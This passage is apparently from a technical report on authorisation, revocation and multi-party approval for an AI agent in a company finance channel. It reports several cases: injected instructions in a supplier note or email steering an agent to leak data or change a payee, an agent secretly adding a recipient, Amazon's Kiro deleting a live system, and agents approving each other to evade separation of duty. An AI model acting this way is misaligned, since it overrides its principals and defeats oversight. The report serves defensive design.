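The "sub" field holds one identifier, so Alice's token has no standard place for Bob. Putting him in "act" would wrongly identify him as acting for Alice. The company can give the agent two tokens or create a combined grant.

With two tokens, the agent uses Alice's to draft payment 740 and Bob's to request its release. Each token has its own scopes and expiry time, and either person can revoke theirs without affecting the other's. The log records whose authority the agent used at each step. However, the agent program holds both tokens and could attach the wrong one, which would make it a confused deputy again. The gateway can catch this by comparing the token's "request" field with the message number on the call. Nothing in the two tokens shows that they concern the same payment, so the gateway also has to link them through the payment number.

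Some actions need both people's authority at once. A report on server failures and late payments needs Carol's access to the logs and Alice's access to the ledger. The agent can fetch the logs and the ledger data separately, each with the right token, but a service that accepts only one token per request could not produce the report itself. Bucci and colleagues list seven properties that delegation needs, one of which is that people must be able to combine delegations from different sources in one request.

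A combined grant would solve that problem by making the group the subject. The authorisation server would store a record, say G-17, that lists Alice, Bob and what each contributed, and the token's "sub" would be G-17. The agent would need only one credential, but every service would have to look up G-17 to see who was behind a request, and some would reject a subject they did not recognise. The company would also have to decide how to combine the permissions, and a union or an intersection would have the same drawbacks as before. If Alice withdrew, the server would have to cancel the whole grant or replace it with one for Bob alone.

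Two tokens fit the finance channel better because drafting and releasing are separate tasks. A combined grant makes sense for an action that neither person may authorise alone, if both have agreed to the same request. In the notation from the previous section, this is "agent for (Alice ∧ Bob)".

### Narrowing a credential with a macaroon

Token exchange requires a call to the authorisation server each time the agent passes on part of its authority. A macaroon is a token whose authority the holder can narrow without contacting anyone. It relies on a keyed hash, H(key, text), which is a short code that is easy to compute with the key and practically impossible to reverse.

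Suppose the gateway has a secret key K and issues a macaroon to the finance agent:

- s₀ = H(K, "finance-agent for Alice, request M-482")
- s₁ = H(s₀, "operation is read_ledger or draft_payment")
- s₂ = H(s₁, "time is before 15:00")

The agent receives the three pieces of text and s₂, but not K, s₀ or s₁. Before it passes the macaroon to the invoice checker, it adds two conditions:

- s₃ = H(s₂, "operation is read_ledger")
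- s₄ = H(s₃, "supplier is the roofing firm")

The checker receives all five pieces of text and s₄. When it makes a call, the gateway starts from K, recomputes the hashes and compares the result with s₄. If they match, it tests every condition against the call. The checker cannot delete the supplier condition, because the shorter list would need s₃, which it cannot work out from s₄. It can add "operation is draft_payment", but this gains it nothing because the earlier condition still applies. In general, if P₀ is the set of calls that the original macaroon allows and each cᵢ is the set of calls that meet condition i, the final macaroon allows

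- Pₙ = P₀ ∩ c₁ ∩ … ∩ cₙ.

Each new condition can remove calls from the set but never add any, which is attenuation.

The hashes do not show who added a condition or who is using the macaroon, so the agent should add "caller is invoice-checker" and the gateway should authenticate the caller. Checking a macaroon requires K, and anyone with K can also create one. Digital certificates avoid that by using signatures, but Bucci and colleagues note that signatures take more computation, especially when a service must verify a long chain. Apideck's *Agent Auth* describes a similar format, Biscuits, that also lets an agent narrow a token before passing it on.

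An attenuated token can still grant more access than the task needs. If the agent omits the supplier condition, the checker can read the whole ledger and every hash will still be correct. Zhou and Zhang describe systems that choose the initial scope by comparing the meaning of a task with the available permissions, including CAPMAS, which combines this with macaroons. Cryptography stops later agents from widening the scope, but a language model may have chosen too broad a scope at the start. Silverlock's task templates reduce that risk.

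Bucci and colleagues argue that banning sub-agents from delegating further makes systems less secure, because a sub-agent can still share its credential or relay requests for another program, and both workarounds hide who acted. *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) does prohibit sub-agents from having their own sub-agents, but workflows that need more steps can use a chain of independent agents, each with its own grant. This answers much of the objection, since developers have a permitted way to add a step. Where no such alternative exists, a company should let agents pass on narrower credentials and keep a record of them.

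### If Alice withdraws and Bob does not

Suppose Alice and Bob have both allowed the agent to read the ledger for them, and Alice then withdraws. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, set out a rule for such cases. They draw delegations as arrows in a graph, starting from a trusted root such as the company. An agent keeps a permission as long as at least one path of valid delegations leads to it from the root. If G is the graph and someone withdraws delegation e, the agents that lose the permission are

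- T(e, G) = reach(G) ∖ reach(G ∖ {e}).

Here reach(G) is everything that the root can reach by following the arrows. The formula compares this set before and after the withdrawal. In the finance channel, each permission needs its own graph:

| Permission | Who delegated it to the agent | After Alice withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| read_ledger | Alice and Bob | The agent and its invoice checker keep it through Bob |
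| draft_payment | Alice | The agent loses it |
| release_payment | Bob | No change |

The table shows what the agent can still do, but not which work should continue. If the agent used Bob's ledger access to continue Alice's task, it would be misusing his authority. The graph should have separate points for "agent on Alice's task" and "agent on Bob's task", so that Alice's task stops while Bob's continues. The invoice checker can keep running because Bob's task still needs it, but the gateway should refuse any call with Alice's message number, M-482.

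Simpler methods get this wrong. Revoking everything below the withdrawn delegation would stop the checker while Bob was using it. If the company revoked only the access visible to its own servers, a checker run by an outside accounting firm might keep access that depended entirely on Alice.

Liu and colleagues tested these methods on 500 runs of workflows built with LangGraph, a toolkit for agents. In all 320 withdrawals where a shared agent had another source of authority, their rule kept the agent running, while revoking everything below the delegation stopped it. This result follows almost directly from the definitions, so it is more useful to know how often agents are shared. Of 47 workflow graphs from 28 open-source applications, 31 had at least one step with several predecessors. That suggests sharing is common, although a link between two steps in a program is not always a grant of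 permission.

When several withdrawals arrive together, the system should remove all the withdrawn delegations before it recalculates access. If Alice and Bob both withdraw read_ledger and the system examines each withdrawal against the original graph, it concludes both times that the other person's delegation is still valid, so the agent keeps access that neither of them still grants. Liu and colleagues found that, in random graphs, examining withdrawals separately missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases.

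Their rule treats delegations as alternatives and does not cover joint approval. If a payment of 14,000 euros needs both Bob and Dana, the release must stop when either of them withdraws, even though the other's approval is still valid.

The rule also does not cover how quickly news of a withdrawal arrives. Liu and colleagues suggest allowing for v × (L + d) calls made with outdated authority, where v is the rate of calls, L is how long a token or stored decision stays valid and d is the delay in delivering the news. If the agent makes two calls a minute, tokens last five minutes and the news takes one minute to arrive, this allows for 2 × (5 + 1) = 12 calls. Token exchange does not prevent outdated calls, because revoking Alice's original token does not automatically revoke tokens that the server issued in exchange for it. In Hardt's protocol, a sub-agent's existing token can last up to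 an hour after its parent loses its grant. The finance channel can reduce the number of outdated calls by having the gateway check a current list of withdrawals before every call.

### Payments already under way

Revocation stops future calls, but a payment may already have left the gateway. If Bob withdraws his authority to release payment 740, the available remedy depends on how far it has got:

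| State of the payment | What the company can do |
|---|---|
| The agent has not requested the release | Refuse the request when it arrives |
| The gateway is waiting for approval | Cancel the request |
| The bank has the request but has not paid | Ask the bank to cancel, if it offers that |
| The bank has not replied | Block retries and ask the bank what happened |
| The bank has paid | Ask the supplier for a refund |

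If Alice withdraws after the agent has drafted the payment, the company needs a rule for whether Bob may still release it. A sensible default is to tell him that Alice has withdrawn and let him decide, because the roofing firm may still be owed the money.

An unanswered request is the hardest case. Zhou and Zhang point out that revoking the authority behind a request prevents a retry but does not show whether the original request succeeded. Until the bank confirms the outcome, the gateway should keep a record of the payment and the authority behind it, and count the 14,000 euros as possibly spent so that another agent cannot spend the same money.

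Before it sends a payment, the gateway should check the remaining budget and reserve the amount in one indivisible step. This prevents two agents from both spending the last of a budget. Each payment also needs an identifier that stays the same if the agent retries it, so that a bank with duplicate detection can recognise the repeat.

Ordinary software usually repeats a failed request exactly. Zhou and Zhang warn that an agent may instead make a new plan after a timeout, with different arguments or another tool. It might split a payment of 14,000 euros into two of 7,000, and neither would look like a retry. The gateway should therefore take the identifier from the invoice, not from the tool call, and refuse further payments for that invoice until it has confirmed the outcome of the earlier attempt. Before each attempt, it should also check that the authority is still valid.

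Similarly, withdrawing read_ledger does not remove ledger entries the agent has already copied into a conversation, so the company needs separate rules for what the agent may do with information it already has.

### Which proposals handle several delegators

Two unrelated proposed standards for agents are both named AAuth. Flanagan (2026) explains in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* that Dick Hardt's version is a new protocol that now feeds into work at the OpenID Foundation, while Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White's extends OAuth. The slides for Rosenberg and White's draft, the IETF's *AI Authorization (AAuth)*, describe agents that act with a user's token instead of a powerful service account, even if the user is only on the phone. The draft also lets a long-running agent ask a person to approve further permissions.

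The IETF's WIMSE working group has adopted the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), a framework by Kasselman and colleagues that combines existing standards. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, has an authorisation specification based on OAuth. Zhou and Zhang also discuss *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, a 2025 proposal by South and colleagues that links users, agents and permission scopes through identity protocols.

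| Proposal | What it offers | Several delegators |
|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | Links between users, agents and scopes | Partial support, according to Liu and colleagues |
| *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (OpenID Foundation) | A review of existing tools and open problems | Raises the problem of a shared agent; partial support, according to Liu and colleagues |
| Hardt's AAuth | A separate identity and key for each agent | Associates an agent with one person or organisation |
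| Rosenberg and White's AAuth | User tokens and human approval through OAuth | Describes an agent acting for one user |
| AIMS | A way to combine existing standards | Puts one user or system in the "sub" field |
| MCP authorisation | OAuth for access to tools | Not supported, according to Liu and colleagues |
| *VERA* | Revocation when an agent has several sources of authority | Yes, if any one source is enough |
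| Bucci and colleagues | A list of requirements for delegation | Requires it but does not define a protocol |

Liu and colleagues assessed the November 2025 version of the MCP specification, and a newer version followed in July 2026. Hardt's definition of a person includes organisations, so the company could be the "person" behind the finance agent. The agent could then serve everyone in the channel, but the company's name in a token would not show whether a request came from Alice or Bob.

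### New protocols or existing standards

Hardt argues that OAuth assumes developers know in advance which services a program will use. They register with each service separately, and the program gets a different identity at each one. But an agent may discover a service halfway through a task and need permission long after the user has left. In Hardt's protocol, AAuth, an agent has one identity that any service can verify without prior registration, and it signs every request. It can also propose a "mission", which describes its task. Once a person approves the mission, a server can judge later requests against it. *Mission Architecture on AAuth* called the protocol a better foundation for agents than OAuth but objected that it lacked a lasting record of the task. *AAuth Now Has a Mission Layer* withdrew most of that objection after Hardt added missions.

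Kasselman and colleagues argue that people often reinvent existing mechanisms because they do not know about them, which duplicates work and produces systems that cannot communicate with each other. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an account of the AIMS work, summarises the principle as "If it exists and works, use it." Another advantage of existing standards is that banks, payment services and identity providers already support many of them. The AIMS group acknowledges some gaps, including that the existing method for asking a user to approve something on their phone does not fit an agent that needs approval in the middle of a task.

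Existing standards are the better choice for the finance channel. The company knows its four employees and six operations in advance, so it gains little from a protocol designed for discovering unfamiliar services. Hardt's approach is more useful for an agent that works across many organisations. With either approach, the gateway would have to keep its own record of which permissions came from Alice and which from Bob, because both are designed around one person per token.

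## Requiring more than one person to approve an action

The gateway's record also has to show when a payment has enough approvals. Under the company's rule, a large payment needs two approvers, neither of whom drafted it. A person can easily follow this rule, but for software to apply it, the rule must also specify exactly what the approvers approve, who counts as a drafter and how long an approval lasts.

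### Turning the payment rule into a check

When the draft of payment 740 is complete, the gateway freezes it and stores the supplier, account number, amount and invoice. The gateway then computes a digest of these details, a short code that in practice no other set of details will produce. Each approval refers to the digest, not to "payment 740" or "the roofing invoice".

For a payment over 10,000 euros with digest h, let A(h) be the people whose approval of h is still valid, E the people who currently hold the approver role, and D everyone who drafted or edited the payment. The gateway may release the payment if and only if

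- |(A(h) ∩ E) ∖ D| ≥ 2.

A(h) is a set of people, so Bob counts once even if he approves more than once. Because E uses current roles, an approval stops counting if the approver moves to another job before the release. D has to include editors, because otherwise Dana could wait for Alice to draft a payment, then change the account number and approve the payment herself.

The gateway needs a stored record to evaluate the condition:

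```
payment:     740, version 1
digest:      9f3c...e1
drafted by:  U-1007 (Alice), through the finance agent, M-482
edited by:   nobody
needs:       2 approvers
expires:     24 hours after the request
approvals:   Bob, digest 9f3c...e1, 14:20
refusals:    none
status:      waiting
```

An edit creates a new version with a new digest, and the names in D carry over from the old version. The gateway should also keep expired and withdrawn approvals, because an investigator may later want to know who agreed to what.

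The gateway should mark the approvals as used in the same indivisible step that sends the payment. The 2026 paper *Agenra* describes a language for writing agents' permissions in which an approval for one exact call counts as used even if the tool fails. This is inconvenient when the bank's server is down, because Bob and Dana have to approve the payment again. But the payment may have gone through even when the call appears to fail, and a new request gives them a reason to check whether it did.

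An expiry time prevents a forgotten approval from releasing money months later. Silence should count as refusal. Zhou and Zhang warn that delayed operations can outlast their approvals, so the gateway should test the condition when the second approval arrives and again when it sends the payment.

### Static and dynamic separation of duty

The set D enforces separation of duty for each payment. The company could instead use the static or dynamic rules of RBAC, which give different results while Dana covers for Alice:

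| Rule | What it forbids | While Dana covers for Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Static | Holding both the clerk and approver roles | Dana cannot become a clerk, so nobody can draft |
| Dynamic | Having both roles active in one session | Dana can draft, switch roles and approve her own draft |
| Per payment | Approving a payment one has drafted or edited | Dana can draft, but can approve only other people's drafts |

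An administrator can check the static rule by reading the list of roles before anyone drafts a payment. This rule suits a company with enough staff to cover every absence. The dynamic rule limits what someone can do with a single hijacked session, but an employee can still commit fraud by switching roles in a later session. The per-payment rule matches what the company wants, but it requires storing each payment's history.

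*ContextNest* (2026) applies a per-item rule to documents that AI agents rely on. The principal who publishes a version of a document must not be its author, even if that principal is a senior reviewer. The system enforces this in the interface that changes a document's status, not in the page that people see. Similarly, hiding the "approve" button from Dana in the finance channel would not be enough if her browser could still send the approval.

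While Alice is away, the company can send a new payment of 14,000 euros only under the dynamic rule, and only because Dana can approve her own draft. Under the per-payment rule, the gateway can count the eligible approvers before Dana starts and warn her that the company needs a third approver, which is better than letting the request expire a day later.

### The Kiro incident and who counts as a separate party

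An agent makes it harder to say who drafted something. An incident in December 2025 at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, led to a public dispute about this. The Financial Times reported that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, to make changes, and that Amazon blamed "user error, not AI error". According to The Decoder's summary, Kiro chose to delete and recreate a customer-facing system, which caused a 13-hour outage in one of two regions in mainland China. Amazon employees told the Financial Times that the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. The engineers normally needed a second person's approval, but in this case they did not.

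Amazon replied publicly that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, and prompted no customer inquiries. An Amazon spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. The Financial Times also described a second incident, which Amazon told the newspaper had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". In its own statement, Amazon called the claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false".

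The argument about AI tools continued in March, after outages in Amazon's shopping business. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quoted a briefing note that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in the outages. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon said only one of the incidents involved AI, and that someone had deleted the reference to AI from the note before the meeting.

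Both accounts of the December incident support treating an agent and its operator as one party in an authorisation model. Even if Kiro had asked the engineer for permission, only one person would have been involved, because the engineer would have been approving work done on their own behalf with their own permissions. Amazon afterwards required peer review for access to its production systems, although The Stack noted that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer. Neither account shows that a second engineer would have spotted the problem.

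GitHub, a service for sharing and reviewing code, already applies this rule to changes made by Copilot, its coding agent. *Review output from Copilot* states that users' own approval of such a change does not count towards the required number of approvals. GitHub explains elsewhere that the person who asked Copilot for a change may approve it, but someone else must also approve it before it can be merged.

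In the finance channel, the drafter is the person whose request the agent was carrying out. If Dana tells the agent to prepare a payment, her name goes into D, as if she had typed the details herself. Substituting the requester for the agent also fixes the weakness in sudo_pair, which would have accepted any human as the second person if the agent had started the session.

Bob's remark that the roofing payment "should go out today" is a harder case. If it became part of the drafting task, the gateway would have to assume he had influenced the draft. Bob could then not approve it, and Dana's approval alone would not be enough. This is another reason to keep his remark out of Alice's task.

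### Binding an approval to the exact request

Suppose the gateway recorded approvals against payment numbers. Bob approves payment 740 at 14:20. At 14:30 a supplier's email leads the agent to change the account number, and at 14:40 Dana approves the changed payment. The gateway counts two approvals and sends 14,000 euros to an account that Bob never saw. If the gateway instead recorded approvals against a digest of the payment details, Bob's and Dana's approvals would count towards different versions. Each version would have only one approval, so the gateway would send neither.

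In *Provable Compliance* (2026), a file of bank payments needs two approvers, and the system issues no authority to execute until both approvals refer to the same digest. European payment rules contain a similar idea for individuals. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) explain in *Approve What, Exactly?* that the code authorising a remote payment must be linked to the amount and the payee, and that changing either invalidates the code.

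Agent software often fails to bind an approval to the specific action approved. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten agent runtimes, the programs that run an agent's cycle of tool calls, and could measure this binding in eight. In four of those, the action that ran could differ from the one the person had approved.

SUDP, the Secret-Use Delegation Protocol, offers a stronger design. Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *SUDP*, separate the requester, usually an agent, from an authoriser who approves the operation and a custodian who holds the secret needed to perform it. In the finance channel, the secret is the bank key and the gateway is the custodian. Releasing payment 740 with Bob's approval would work like this:

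1. The agent proposes an operation o. It specifies the action, its target and limits, who may carry it out, when the permission expires and how many times anyone may use it.
2. The gateway issues a random single-use token r.
3. Bob's device displays o. If he approves, the device computes β = H(label ‖ r ‖ H(o)) and signs β with a key that never leaves it. H is a function that computes digests, ‖ means joining pieces of data, and the label marks what the signature is for.
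4. The gateway marks r as used, computes β again from the operation it has received and checks Bob's signature against the result.
5. If the signature matches, the gateway uses the bank key itself and returns only the result to the agent.

If anyone changes the account number after step 3, the gateway gets a different β and the signature check fails. The token prevents anyone from submitting Bob's approval twice. The token lasts only minutes, so if the rule gives approvers a day to respond, the gateway should issue it when Bob opens the request, not when Alice makes it.

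The digest protects only the data it is computed from. If the approval depends on the invoice, the operation o must also include a digest of the invoice file. Yu, Geng and colleagues also require the gateway and Bob's device to write out the operation in exactly the same way. If a program joined the fields without separators, invoice 12 for 3400 euros and invoice 123 for 400 euros would both become "123400" and get the same digest.

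SUDP has one authoriser per operation, so a two-approver rule needs an addition. The gateway can collect separate signatures from Bob and Dana, each with its own token, and check that both cover the same H(o). However, SUDP lets every enrolled credential unlock the stored secret by itself, so that losing one device does not lock everyone out. Bob's approval alone would let the gateway use the bank key, and only the gateway's software would make it wait for Dana's. To avoid relying on that software, the company would have to split the key so that the gateway could use it only after both had approved.

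A valid signature also doesn't prove that Bob saw the right details. Kodathala and colleagues point out that a passkey, a common kind of signing credential, signs whatever it receives without displaying it. Bob relies on the page to show him the details, so trusted code has to draw that page from the frozen request.

### How much a second approver helps

Requiring more approvals makes it harder for a bad payment to get through, but also makes it more likely that a good one will get stuck. If each of n approvers independently says yes with probability p, the probability of at least k approvals is

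- P(k, n, p) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from k to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i people from n. For a good payment, let p be 0.9, the chance that an approver is reachable and responds in time. For a bad one, let p be 0.1, the chance that an approver wrongly agrees.

| Rule | Good payment goes out | Bad payment goes out |
|---|---|---|
| One approver, no substitute | 90% | 10% |
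| Two of two | 81% | 1% |
| Two of three | 97.2% | 2.8% |
| Three of three | 72.9% | 0.1% |

When two of three approvers must agree, the probability that a good payment is approved by its deadline is 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ = 0.972, and the probability that a bad payment is approved is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028. With Bob and Dana as the only approvers, nearly one good payment in five would miss its deadline. A third approver reduces that to about one in 36. The chance of approving a bad payment nearly triples, because any of three pairs could now approve it, but it is still much lower than with a single approver.

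These figures apply to eligible approvers. If the company appoints a third approver and Dana drafts the payment, only two approvers are eligible and both must approve, so the chance of success is again 81%. A company whose approvers often draft payments needs a fourth approver.

When a payment needs approval from two of three people, the gateway may release it on the second approval while the third person is still reading, so that person's objection may come too late. If the company wants an approver's objection to stop a payment, it should allow a short delay between the second approval and the release.

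### When both approvers read the same summary

The low error rates depend on the approvers judging independently. Suppose Bob and Dana both decide by reading the agent's summary, "Roofing invoice, matches the purchase order, due today". If a false invoice has misled the agent, the summary will mislead both of them.

Let s be the probability that the summary hides the problem completely, in which case everyone approves. Otherwise each person independently makes a mistake with probability e. The probability that both approve a bad payment is

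- s + (1 − s)e².

If s is 5% and e is about 5.3%, each approver still wrongly approves 10% of bad payments, as before. But when two approvers must both agree, they wrongly approve 5.3% of bad payments instead of 1%. When any two of three must agree, the rate is 5.8% instead of 2.8%. Even requiring ten approvals would not bring the rate below 5%, because for 5% of bad payments, nobody who relies on the summary can see the problem.

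Kodathala and colleagues demonstrated this with language models as approvers. In one example, a user asked an agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent secretly added another recipient. Fifteen models read the agent's description, which left out the extra recipient, and all fifteen approved. When they saw a card that trusted software had generated from the actual call, all fifteen refused. Across all the tests, the card raised the share of attacks that the models caught from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of placeholder text in the test material. The experiment shows how much approval depends on the information provided, but it had no human approvers, so it doesn't show how carefully Bob and Dana would read that information.

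A reviewer who sees accurate details of the final action may still not have enough information to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look right, so the reviewer can see the problem only by connecting the file to an earlier step.

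They tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, who each judged six legitimate and six unsafe requests:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| The exact tool arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| Also the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% |

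Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. It is uncertain whether the rearranged screen is better than the log, because after adjustment the difference could plausibly be anywhere from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. People made as many mistakes with the rearranged screen as with the log when violations ran through several intermediate steps. The facts on the last two screens come from a recorder that never uses the agent's own account. However, the software that finds the consequences can miss some, and it detected 89.2% of violations in a separate test.

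For the roofing payment, the gateway should show the supplier, account number and amount from the frozen request, along with who drafted it and what the company has already paid on the invoice. It should also show when someone last changed the supplier's bank details, because Bob might otherwise trust an account number that matches the register but was only added yesterday.

Approvers can share other sources of error. Barrett, Joyner and colleagues, in *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter of a Google book on secure systems, warn that centrally managed workstations weaken multi-party authorisation, because an attacker who can take over one can probably take over several. For very risky operations, Google has the requester confirm the request on a separate, more secure phone. Barrett and colleagues also warn about social pressure, as when an engineer feels unable to refuse a manager. They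 suggest letting people refer an approval to a security team afterwards, or independently auditing a share of approvals. The finance channel can reduce one kind of pressure by hiding Bob's decision from Dana until she has made hers.

### Approval fatigue

People who see many requests may stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Users could approve that many without being careless, because most of the commands are probably safe. By contrast, they reject 39% of the plans that the agent asks them to approve.

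Anthropic also ran a controlled study in which 1,053 paid testers used the agent, and it replaced one of each tester's approval prompts with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If two such reviewers judged independently, both would approve a dangerous command about 69% of the time early on and 90% of the time later. The testers had none of their own work at risk, and Anthropic was testing an automated alternative to its own prompts, so these rates may not apply to finance staff who approve a few payments a day. But they show that the 10% error rate in the calculations is optimistic for some kinds of review.

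Reviewers' behaviour on real projects also changes over time. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code by AI agents on GitHub. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. The average number of comments per review fell by 22% from their earliest reviews to their latest. Approval rates for human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient. However, the agents' code may have improved, and the study had no direct measure of its quality.

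Approval is a less reliable safeguard when prompts are uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, prompts did not make a command's effect clear. In interviews and a survey, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that software practitioners sometimes skipped reviews because they were tired or short of time, so repeated approvals are poor evidence that someone trusts the agent. People who use automatic approval may still be paying attention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced users approved automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often.

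Anthropic's answer is to have an automated classifier check most actions. In its study, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands and, unlike the testers, did not get worse as sessions went on. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, had responded to an earlier approval figure of 93% by arguing that human oversight was not working as designed. But Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, and a large payment is closer to such a change than to a routine command.

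The company can reserve its approvers' attention for decisions that need it. If it makes 200 payments a month, 15 of them over the threshold, the present rule requires 185 + 2 × 15 = 215 approvals. Requiring two approvers for every payment would take 400 approvals, and the approvers might give each one less thought. The gateway should also merge duplicate requests and limit how many the agent can have waiting, since an agent that keeps asking may eventually get approval. Yu, Jia and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and checking long unbroken runs of approvals.

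### Whether an agent may be an approver

Some systems let an agent cast one of the two votes, which may make sense if automated checks catch more dangerous commands than tired people do. In SUDP, the authoriser may be an agent, provided its authority ultimately comes from someone else. GitHub announced in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) that Copilot's approval of a proposed code change can count towards the required number of approvals. The feature is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to particular files. If someone adds new code after Copilot approves, GitHub cancels the approval, as it would for a human reviewer.

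A second agent may not provide an independent judgement, especially if it uses the same language model as the finance agent. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) quotes an analyst who observed that people cannot approve their own requests, but agents can do so "by routing through each other". If Dana runs both agents, their two approvals should count as a single approval from her. At a minimum, *OpenPort Protocol* (2026) requires that the credentials an agent uses for its work not be sufficient to approve high-risk changes.

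The finance channel can benefit from an automated reviewer without counting its vote as an approval. The gateway would require two human approvals and no objection from the reviewer. The reviewer could then stop a bad payment that Bob and Dana had approved by mistake, but if it mistakenly approved a payment, both human approvals would still be needed. A mistaken objection would delay a good payment, so the head of finance should be able to overrule it.

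The company could let the head of finance's advance permission for invoices under 500 euros from registered suppliers cover approval as well as drafting. The head of finance would remain responsible for those payments. This arrangement would not suit the 14,000-euro payment, because the company wants two people to look at the same request and answer for it.

### Approval services from AWS and Google

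Several companies sell multi-party approval as a feature, mostly to protect administrators' accounts. Snowflake, which stores and analyses companies' data, presents its *Multi-party Approval* as a defence against ransomware, because an attacker who takes over one administrator's account cannot disable protections alone. The services from AWS and Google show how differently designers can interpret the same idea:

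| | AWS | Google Workspace | Finance channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it protects | A short list of backup operations | Sensitive administrator settings | Payments over 10,000 euros |
| Approvals needed | At least two, from a team of at least three | One, from another administrator | Two, from people who did not draft or edit the payment |
| Requester's own permission | Must be able to perform the operation | Must be able to change the setting | Needs only the right to request a release |
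| If nobody answers | Request expires after 24 hours | Request expires after three days | Request expires after 24 hours |

AWS advises requiring fewer approvals than the team has members, which is consistent with the arithmetic for requiring two approvals from a team of three. Approvers also leave or stop responding, so AWS introduced test requests that show whether they are still reachable (*Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining*, 2026).

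Once a request has enough approvals, AWS automatically runs the operation with the requester's permissions. According to AWS's *How Multi-party approval works*, the requester must have those permissions when making the request and still have them when it is approved. Approval therefore adds a condition to the requester's existing authority. Alice could not start a release under that design, but the finance channel gives clerks a separate right to request one.

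In Google's *Multi-party approval for sensitive actions*, the reviewer must also hold the privilege to change the setting. The system shows the reviewer the current and proposed values, and temporarily blocks a new request that conflicts with a pending one. The finance gateway should copy both features, so that Bob can see what changed between two versions of a payment and only one version can be open for approval.

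These services also have to protect the approvers' identities. An administrator who can reset Dana's password could log in as her and vote. Since February, AWS (2026) has sent a six-digit code to the approver's registered email address for each vote. The code helps show who voted but, unlike a signature over a digest, does not identify what they voted for.

Anyone who can change an approval rule alone can avoid it. If Bob could add a friend to the approver role or raise the threshold to 20,000 euros, he would not need Dana's approval. According to AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval*, changes to an active team need that team's approval. The company should apply the same principle to its list of approvers and its threshold. It should also keep a separate emergency procedure for when too few approvers are available. Barrett and colleagues call this "breakglass" access and recommend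 that co-workers review every use afterwards so that it does not become routine.

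## Controlling what the agent may tell each person

Approval rules control what the agent does, but not who learns what it finds out. Suppose Bob asks in the channel whether the company can afford the roofing payment after it pays salaries. Bob may read both the ledger and payroll, so the gateway lets the agent read them for him. The agent replies in the channel that salaries will cost 212,000 euros this month and leave 60,000 in the account. The agent stayed within Bob's permissions, but Alice now knows the salary total, and Carol knows both figures.

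### How information gets from one user to another

The agent could send its answer to Bob privately, but the figures may stay in the language model's input and turn up in a later reply to Alice. The agent may also save a note about them in long-term memory, where a search on Carol's behalf could find it. Some systems cache earlier answers to save time, so Alice might receive Bob's answer by asking the same question. Silverlock calls this kind of reuse "an authorization bug".

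In August 2026 Silverlock named this the multiplayer access control problem. Information passes through retrieval, the language model, caches and delivery. The tokens that identify the agent and the person it acts for don't record where each piece of that information came from or who may see it. Silverlock knew of no widely deployed system that protects information through all these stages, and would not say that anyone could build one today.

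### Leaving the decision to the language model

The simplest approach is to tell the language model who may know what and trust it to comply. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models judge what to pass on at work. It drew on contextual integrity, a theory that whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on the sender, the recipient, the person it concerns, the type of data and the terms on which people share it.

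The benchmark has 125 simulated tasks, in which an agent searches an employee's emails, chats and meeting transcripts and then writes to someone. Each task normally includes four items that the recipient needs and four that the recipient should not see. The tasks are split equally between messages to superiors, subordinates, peers, people elsewhere in the organisation and outsiders. These are the averages for four of the nine language models tested:

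| Language model | Tasks with at least one leak | Sensitive items leaked | Needed items passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.8% | 6.1% | 53.1% |
| GPT-5 | 27.8% | 11.2% | 93.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 31.1% | 14.6% | 96.2% |
| Grok-3 | 50.9% | 26.7% | 95.0% |

DeepSeek-R1 leaked the least, but it also left out nearly half of what recipients needed. Leaks were more common in messages to superiors than to subordinates. When users listed useful sources without first removing sensitive ones, the share of tasks in which GPT-5 leaked something nearly doubled. Instructions to withhold sensitive information reduced that share from 27.8% to about 22%, but GPT-5 then passed on only 81% to 85% of the needed items.

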